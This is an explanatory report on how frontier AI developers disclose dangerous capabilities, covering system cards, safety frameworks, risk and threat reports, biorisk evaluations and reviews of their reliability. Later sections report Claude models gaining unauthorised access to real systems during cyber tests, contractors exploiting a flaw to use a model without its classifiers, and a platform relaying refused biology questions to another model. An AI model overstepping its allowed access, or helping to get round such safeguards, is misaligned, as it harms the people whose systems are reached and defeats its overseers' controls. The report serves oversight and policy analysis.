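# Voluntary public disclosure of frontier AI risks by developers, and its effect on policy

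## What do AI developers disclose about dangerous capabilities, and to whom?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish accounts of the harm those models could do. They may disclose, for example, that a new model might help a novice make a biological weapon or that it can break into well-defended computer systems, and describe what they have done about it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set an early precedent in 2019, when no law required it to. Legislators have since made parts of the practice compulsory, but much of what companies publish is still voluntary.

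Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. These developers write most about severe dangers. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies and found three recurring dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research and so speeds up AI development. Several companies widen the weapons category to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some add misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

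Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. METR gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Anthropic ran trials with novices, measured how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

The trials with novices measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available means. Uplift depends a good deal on what those other means are. OpenAI's definition of a dangerous level of biological ability compares the model with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A new model may therefore give a novice little uplift over last year's chatbot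 but a large uplift over the tools of 2021.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised in advance to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented route to harm, and OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place during development. Some safeguards limit what users can do with a model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, vet customers, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the other protections.

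### Four kinds of document

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English, but declined to publish the full version, citing the risk that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a small version at once and larger ones in May and August while watching for misuse, then published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of any. Although the danger looks modest now, OpenAI had publicly named a risk in its own product and delayed the full release because of it.

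System cards have made it routine for developers to disclose dangerous capabilities. A developer publishes a card with a new model, describing the tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 reported that more than fifty outside experts had tried to draw harmful output from the model. They found, among other things, that it could shorten a would-be weapon-maker's research by producing information that was public but hard to find. Later cards are much longer. A 2026 card from Anthropic covers training data, outside testing and a series of chemical and biological evaluations, including individual tests of RNA sequence design. In a typical entry, the card for *ChatGPT agent*, a 2025 OpenAI product that carries out tasks on its own computer, states that OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive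 evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Developers also revise cards after release. OpenAI (2026) amended its card for GPT-6 Astra twice in the last ten days of September, once to add results from updated alignment tests and once to cover a new product built on the model.

A safety framework sets out in advance what a company must do in response to the kind of results that a system card reports. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more later made the same promise. By December 2025 twelve frameworks existed, and they varied a lot. All twelve described safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development.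 Cohere's was mostly about malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, with little on catastrophic risks.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For this threshold, the policy gives both Anthropic's own plan and a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep up its existing classifiers, access controls and security. The recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation at this threshold but declines to guarantee that it will.

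Anthropic separated its plan from its recommendations in February 2026. Earlier versions of the document had committed the company to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Even if that argument is sound, the change shows that Anthropic can rewrite the document, whose July 2026 version was the ninth in under three years.

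The risk report, the newest of the four, assesses the catastrophic risk from all of a developer's models together and appears on a schedule. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report for Anthropic that covered only misalignment, with a review by METR. The company now promises a full report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, lists what such a report adds to a system card: an assessment of safeguards as well as models, coverage of models that only staff use, and an overall rating for each danger. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risks from sabotage by its own models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

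Six months later, the August report raised the misalignment risk rating to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, which staff were already using heavily for coding and data generation. System cards are published when a model is released, so the public might never have learned about Model 2 from one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted an admission later in the report that most coverage had overlooked. For eleven months, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations.

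Threat reports describe what a developer's own investigators have found people trying to do with its models, whereas evaluations show what a model could help someone do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, followed three such reports in 2025. It covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, conventional weapons and biology.

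One of Anthropic's five biological cases began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered the chikungunya virus to make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service, disguised where its traffic came from, and passed refused questions on to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The company believes that no private firm had previously published evidence of possible biological-weapons misuse of its own product. It does not assert that the people involved in the cases, who are working scientists, meant harm.

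### Voluntary or required, public or confidential, finding or forecast

On its transparency page, Anthropic classifies its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as a document meant to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and other rules. The compliance framework covers a wider range of subjects, including cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the voluntary policy. In the voluntary policy, Anthropic also promises risk reports and outside review of them.

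California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessment with each new frontier model. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to regulators. Developers can still choose whether to publish company-wide risk reports like Anthropic's, threat reports, warnings about unreleased models, and most of the detail in system cards.

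Many disclosures are only partly public. Anthropic published its September threat report but left out the names of the institutions, countries, pathogens and techniques in its biological cases, and it shared information about some of these cases privately with authorities and affected AI companies. Developers withhold some details because of information hazards, meaning that publishing true information can cause harm, and others because of trade secrets, contracts or privacy. Anthropic's policy is to mark every redaction in the public version of its risk reports and to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. Brundage and colleagues conclude that publication alone cannot give outsiders good grounds for trust, since much of what they would need to see should stay confidential, and propose giving independent auditors access to it.

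*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share information through non-public channels, with the recipients depending on the type of information. Developers would send details of training runs and planned products only to government, because these are commercially sensitive. They would report test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards to government, independent experts, and any other developers that contribute reports of their own.

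*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) focuses on speed. It adapts a practice from cybersecurity, where a researcher who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Under the proposal, whoever finds a dangerous ability in a model reports it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator passes serious cases to the agencies that could act on them, giving them as much time as possible before the news becomes public. In one worked example, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and government and industry use the same ability to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar without a government coordinator in 2026, when it gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work.

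For a time, the United States required developers to disclose safety-test results to the federal government confidentially. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied this requirement to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on genetic data. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that officials could make full use of the results, partly because no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Confidential contact between developers and governments now happens largely through agreements. Anthropic, for example, has its models tested by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

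Disclosures also differ in whether the model they concern exists yet. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, from June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level. This forecast gave governments some warning, but there was no model yet to test. The ChatGPT agent card, a month later, reported a finding, though a hedged one. So did an August 2026 statement about the model that became GPT-6 Astra, which was finished enough to test but not yet on sale. OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" one day after reaching that conclusion, and gave transparency towards the public and the security community as its reason. Headlines easily turn "cannot rule out" into "can", but OpenAI did make the stronger claim when it released Astra, which it described as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

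### What reporting is supposed to achieve

Kolt and colleagues give three goals for reporting, and each is in effect a prediction about how people will respond to information.

The most obvious reason for disclosure is to make people aware of dangerous capabilities. Frontier models often turn out to have abilities that nobody predicted, so developers, officials and experts need to know when and how a model fails, including when it nearly causes harm. Existing databases of AI incidents are of limited use for this because they record harm that has already happened.

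Disclosure can also improve practice among developers. A company that learns of a rival's discovery can tighten its own thresholds, emergency plans or customer checks. Kolt and colleagues also expect scrutiny to push less careful companies to spend more on safety, but their argument relies on outsiders being able to verify companies' claims and on rules that make reporting mandatory. A company may not feel the same pressure from a report whose contents it chose itself.

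The last goal is to inform regulators. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models, which Kolt and colleagues take as a sign that lawmakers could see little of what companies were building. They argue that timely reports would help officials write rules that fit the technology and act on dangers that only a state can handle. For instance, national security experts who learned of a new biological or cyber capability could propose further tests or new controls.

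Kolt and colleagues propose reporting to trusted recipients, not the general public, and they do not measure whether any of these effects occur. A published system card also reaches voters, journalists and investors, and officials receive it without the sensitive parts, so the three effects may be weaker or stronger than under the proposed scheme. For the third goal, Kolt and colleagues say the receiving agency needs secure systems, technical staff, independence and the legal authority to act, a combination they thought governments still had to build up. The agency needs these for public disclosure too.

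## How does a company conclude that a model might help make a biological or chemical weapon?

A company starts with a threat model, which describes the person it fears and how that person would try to make a weapon. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns someone with basic technical training who wants to make a kind of weapon that already exists. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave the example of "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", the Oklahoma City bomber. Anthropic assumes that such a person would need months and would return to the model with dozens of questions, because many of the steps are easy to get wrong. It therefore worries much more about sustained guidance than about single facts. If one long session were enough to produce a usable plan, Anthropic would have less confidence in its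 safeguards.

Nearly all the evidence behind companies' statements about "chemical and biological" capability concerns biology. Anthropic thinks a chemical attacker would have to carry out many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to notice. In 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis from the British and American government institutes. OpenAI uses its biology tests as the indicator for both kinds of weapon.

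Nobody can ethically test the real task, so companies use substitutes. Written questions are the cheapest. In other tests, the model carries out a long task with software tools, or specialists spend a few days trying to get dangerous help from it (red-teaming). Uplift trials, which need human participants, cost the most. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version, a model without its trained refusals, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They also pay outside organizations for much of the expertise. The consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the contractor Signature Science all worked on the tests behind the two findings that follow.

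### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of stronger safeguards it had never used before. The package combined classifiers aimed at biological weapons with more than a hundred security controls to protect the model's weights.

Most of the tests behind the decision were what Anthropic calls rule-out tests. A model that scores below a set level lacks an ability it would need to help someone make a weapon, so the company can conclude that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test requires a higher score, and a model that reaches it has shown the worrying ability. Opus 4's main results on the lower threshold were mixed.

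| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People's written plans, with and without the model | Up to 2.8 times the control score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks done by the model | Below 0.5 rules out; above 0.8 rules in | 0.83 and 0.72 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line, as was the previous model |
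| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 | Beat experts on 17 |
| Four public sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Deloitte specialists' red-teaming | No fixed line | Substantially more risk in parts of the process |

In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The ratio, 2.53, was barely within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, and the groups were very small. If the control group had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been over 2.8. Every participant also made at least one critical error, so no plan would have worked as written.

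Other results were hard to use. Anthropic could no longer learn anything from the image questions, because its previous model had already beaten the experts. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, and Anthropic didn't trust the human grading. After three days with the model, Deloitte's specialists thought it would help considerably with some steps, but it still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

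Anthropic's policy covered unclear results like these. According to the company's announcement, the stronger safeguards applied both to a model that had reached the threshold and to one that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Deloitte wrote reports and scored plans, but Anthropic itself decided that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It reserved the right to remove the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

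According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous release to apply the safeguards to its next top model, whether or not it found them necessary, because it wanted practice in running them. The activation is therefore weaker evidence about the risks of Opus 4 than it looks, since Anthropic would probably have done the same if the results had been somewhat less worrying.

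Anthropic published most of the scores in the table but withheld some thresholds and results it considered too sensitive. It gave the complete assessment to its outside testers. It also withheld the details of its threat models, saying they might encourage someone to try to make a weapon. A US government agency does the testing for nuclear and radiological weapons and shares only high-level results with Anthropic.

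### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI's decision two months later rested on a different argument, because ChatGPT agent was not much better at biology than the company's previous models. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, although all of them beat the human average of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than OpenAI's other models but below the median of 19 PhD scientists. On a test of tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up at the bench or from colleagues, OpenAI's models outscored at least four in five PhD-level experts but fell short of the experts' consensus answers.

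The agent's clearest gain over the older model o3 came from its ability to search. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that depended on finding obscure publications, and it answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio rated the two about equal on tasks that needed little searching.

Seven biosecurity experts then spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They expected it to help most with graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. This assessment fits OpenAI's threshold poorly, since a High rating depends on meaningful help to novices.

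OpenAI chose the High rating anyway, as a precaution. Its main reason was that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements can take a model past it even if no single one looks important. This approach is sensible, because a company that compares each model only with the last one might never notice that the threshold has been crossed. But no particular score determined the rating, so an outsider can't tell which result would have led OpenAI to decide otherwise.

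*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that with this rating OpenAI was for the first time calling a system safe because of its safeguards, and no longer just because the model lacked dangerous abilities. OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same High rating.

The two companies had also gathered different kinds of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI based its finding on questions, tasks for the model and expert opinion, and did not compare people working with and without the product.

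### "It can" and "we cannot rule out that it can"

Both findings were only that a model might be risky. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Kaplan told TIME. Anthropic felt the model was close enough to warrant caution.

The weaker conclusion, that a company "cannot rule out" the danger, follows from how rule-out tests work. If making a weapon requires troubleshooting experiments, a model that can't troubleshoot is no great danger. If the model can troubleshoot, the company loses one reason for reassurance but still doesn't know whether the model could guide a beginner through everything else. To show that it could, the company needs a test much closer to the real task. Anthropic describes such tests as much harder to run, typically because they involve human trials. "Cannot rule out" may therefore mean that a model is dangerous, or that it can do the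 tasks in the easier tests and nobody has finished the harder ones.

In February 2026, nine months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from that model and its successors. It had not repeated the novice uplift trial on its newer flagship, Claude Opus 4.6, and published the Opus 4 figures instead. Anthropic now runs that trial only on weaker models, to see whether they can do without the stronger safeguards. This saves money, since the flagship gets the safeguards in any case, but the company learns less about whether the original precaution was necessary.

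Early news coverage blurred the distinction. Fortune (2025) reported that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had written that it had no definitive evidence of this. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) left the uncertainty out of its headline but included it in the first sentence, which said the model "might" raise the risk. Specialists saw the same finding as a sign of good practice. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof.

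### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, which it now calls CB-1 and CB-2. CB-2, the higher threshold, covers helping capable teams make new weapons that could cause a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Most of the uncertainty in 2026 concerns this threshold. Anthropic thinks an attack with a novel weapon is highly unlikely, since a team would have to try to make one, succeed and then use it, but it could do more damage than an attack with a known weapon.

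If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic promises to extend its classifiers to a wider range of biological questions and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting the most worrying threats early. Anthropic said in its February report that it might not want to go much further. Blocking everything that could help design a new pathogen would also block a lot of useful medical research, and the company wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would justify that loss.

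In the February evidence on novel weapons, Opus 4.6 appeared more capable in tests of the model alone than in tests with people. It scored 0.60 on questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. It passed the upper line on three of six computational biology tasks and the lower line on all six, whereas Opus 4 had been clearly below the lower line on four of them. But the protocols that PhD-level experts wrote with the model for reconstructing a difficult virus contained 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the danger. Red-teamers found the model good at summarising literature and producing ideas quickly, but poor at telling the good ideas from the implausible ones. Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold therefore depended heavily on the tests with people.

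The margin on those tests has since narrowed. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people who used the model in a virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, which is still well above 1.8.

In May, Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The current version covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Such a model would let a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs do what otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, Anthropic calls this a clarification. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers it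 a narrowing, because a model might contribute to a new weapon without replacing a specialist. The new threshold is broader in one respect, since it requires only damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old one required damage far beyond it.

Anthropic later judged its Mythos 5 model to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In the same passage, it wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This statement has none of the hedging of 2025 and is very close to the threshold that the company had in February. It doesn't settle whether Mythos 5 would have crossed that threshold, which also specified the scale of the damage. But a reader who knows only that the model is below CB-2 would miss the more alarming finding that it can help such actors significantly.

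Anthropic has become a little firmer about known weapons. In February it wrote that its best models "potentially" met the threshold. By the August Risk Report, it was acting as though the models had crossed it, according to a news item carried by the brokerage Webull. Zvi noticed that the report also retroactively raised a February risk rating from very low to low. The change appears in the report's weapons section, where Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

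Later judgements follow the same pattern. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, from July, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons. According to an outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 after the August report. The review highlights how much that judgement depends on tests with people.

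### What happened in a real laboratory

All of these trials end with a written plan and don't test whether a beginner could carry it out. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, within weeks of the Opus 4 decision. The usual criticism is that a written test can't measure the hands-on skills biology depends on, such as keeping cells uncontaminated or noticing that they look unhealthy.

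In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone first got four hours of training in using such models. For eight weeks they worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions, on tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

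Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The detailed results are somewhat less reassuring, because the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was widest in cell culture, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the comparison group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a pooled analysis that was not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance.

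Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but few people in either group did. As a result, they calculate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. A null result from a trial this small is decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The trial bears on the precautionary findings because participants could use Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had activated ASL-3. The results are consistent with Anthropic's claim that it could not rule out meaningful help from the model, since access may have raised success rates by a factor of up to 2.6. But they weigh against reading the ASL-3 decision as proof that Opus 4 could enable a beginner to make a virus. The 2.6 figure is not comparable to Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, because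 Anthropic compared the grades of written plans, while the trial compared success rates in the laboratory. The trial was also easier than reality in some ways. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and didn't require participants to join them into one continuous project.

Anthropic had conceded much of the criticism about hands-on skill in advance. In the Opus 4 card, it called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world tasks and said it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world. In its defence, it said that it had still kept a strict threshold, to be conservative, and that some experts think the importance of tacit knowledge is overstated. It was also funding longer studies of laboratory skill. OpenAI adds that a score on any such test is a lower bound, because better prompting or tools might get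 more out of the same model.

The laboratory results partly support both sides. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn things from watching a procedure that they don't learn from text. But more than half of the people without AI mastered cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit skill. Participants struggled far more with assembling DNA. The models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials, and beginners couldn't recognise the bad answers, although Opus 4 had matched or beaten the human baseline on a written test of the same subject.

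That makes it risky to apply the result to later models. The trial ended in August 2025, and a model that stopped making such errors could help a beginner much more, even without teaching hands-on lab skills. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case, and note that newer specialised systems already make fewer mistakes in sequence analysis. The trial also provides little evidence about CB-2, where the feared user is a trained team that can spot a wrong answer.

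## How complete and reliable are the disclosures?

Anthropic and OpenAI published enough test results for outsiders to debate the Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent findings. Other disclosures give readers less information to assess. A company may publish nothing, publish too late for anyone to act, leave out the evidence behind its conclusion, or make errors. The best-known openness scores mostly measure whether companies publish or promise to publish.

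### What the scores count

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks for the organisation SaferAI. They gave each framework a percentage on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so the field's immaturity doesn't fully explain the low scores.

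On the transparency criterion, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI each scored 75% and Google DeepMind scored 25%. These scores are for what the companies' frameworks promise rather than how much the companies publish. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does, and that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company that promises to publish therefore keeps its marks even if it publishes late.

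Many of the commitments are also too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken them. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps such as pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to the companies than to anyone trying to hold those companies accountable.

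The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives credit for published information, not for promises to publish it. In its December 2025 edition, companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although both the questions and the list of companies had changed. IBM, which doesn't build frontier models, scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Many of the questions are about topics such as training data and computing power, so a company could score well without having said much about catastrophic risk.

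The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader still. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in six domains, many of them about practices beyond a written framework. Outside experts assign letter grades based on the evidence, and in December 2025 the highest was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the grade combines written policies and conduct, it can't show whether a company kept a particular promise to publish. None of the three scores is designed to determine whether a published finding is correct.

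### Late and missing reports

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's term for a system card. A Google product head told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental, and Google published a short card about three weeks after the launch. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later. xAI's framework still scored 75% for transparency that December.

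OpenAI's explanation is better than Google's, because a card for a stronger model may already cover most of what a weaker one can do. Google's is harder to accept because the public could use its "experimental" model. Both explanations relied on categories that the companies defined themselves.

A system card has an obvious due date, but a company that discovers its own mistake has to choose between disclosing it quickly and investigating it fully first. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to others during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts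 because they wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

The search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access, and found no other case as serious. It published the correction on 9 September. Disclosing three incidents in July and correcting the count later seems better than staying silent until September. But when Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage in its February report, it did not know that one of its models had broken into someone else's system the month before.

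### The contractor filters

The gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers is a more serious example of the same problem. The Next Web, drawing on the August Risk Report, reported that the gap affected platforms where contractors talk to models and judge the answers to produce training data. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the kind of attacker described in its lower biological threshold.

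The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached the people and programs that normally review them.

To check for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

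Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, which fits its view that an attacker would need sustained help. The conclusion depends heavily on one model's ability to detect problems in 133 million exchanges, because people read fewer than a hundred of the transcripts it flagged. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

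Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and it later raised its February rating because of this omission. A more detailed report would not have helped outside readers find the mistake, because the company itself was unaware of it, but an assessor with access to the systems might have found it.

An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The public heard of both failures in August, four months after Anthropic had dealt with them.

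Much of what Anthropic disclosed was unflattering. Zvi's commentary has headings for a production training run in which the company trained directly on misaligned behaviour, and for unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Comparing companies by the failures they admit is therefore risky, because a company may look more careless than its rivals simply because it disclosed more.

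### What METR's reviews found

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from very low to low after the cybersecurity incidents, though it said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. It said it was allowing for uncertainty, and senior people had argued both for and against the change.

The public knows about that argument because Anthropic published a review of the draft report by its own model, Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the section as candid overall but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment. Anthropic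 called the criticisms fair. A Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude models, as the review acknowledged, but these criticisms are specific enough for staff to check.

METR provided the outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage but did neither. METR showed the company a draft and changed none of its conclusions afterward.

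Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk rating of low was correct, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with the rating mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

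METR's agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low because the models are limited, each more capable model weakens the reason for believing that it is low. Readers of the public version would also have overrated the monitoring, even if every published sentence was accurate.

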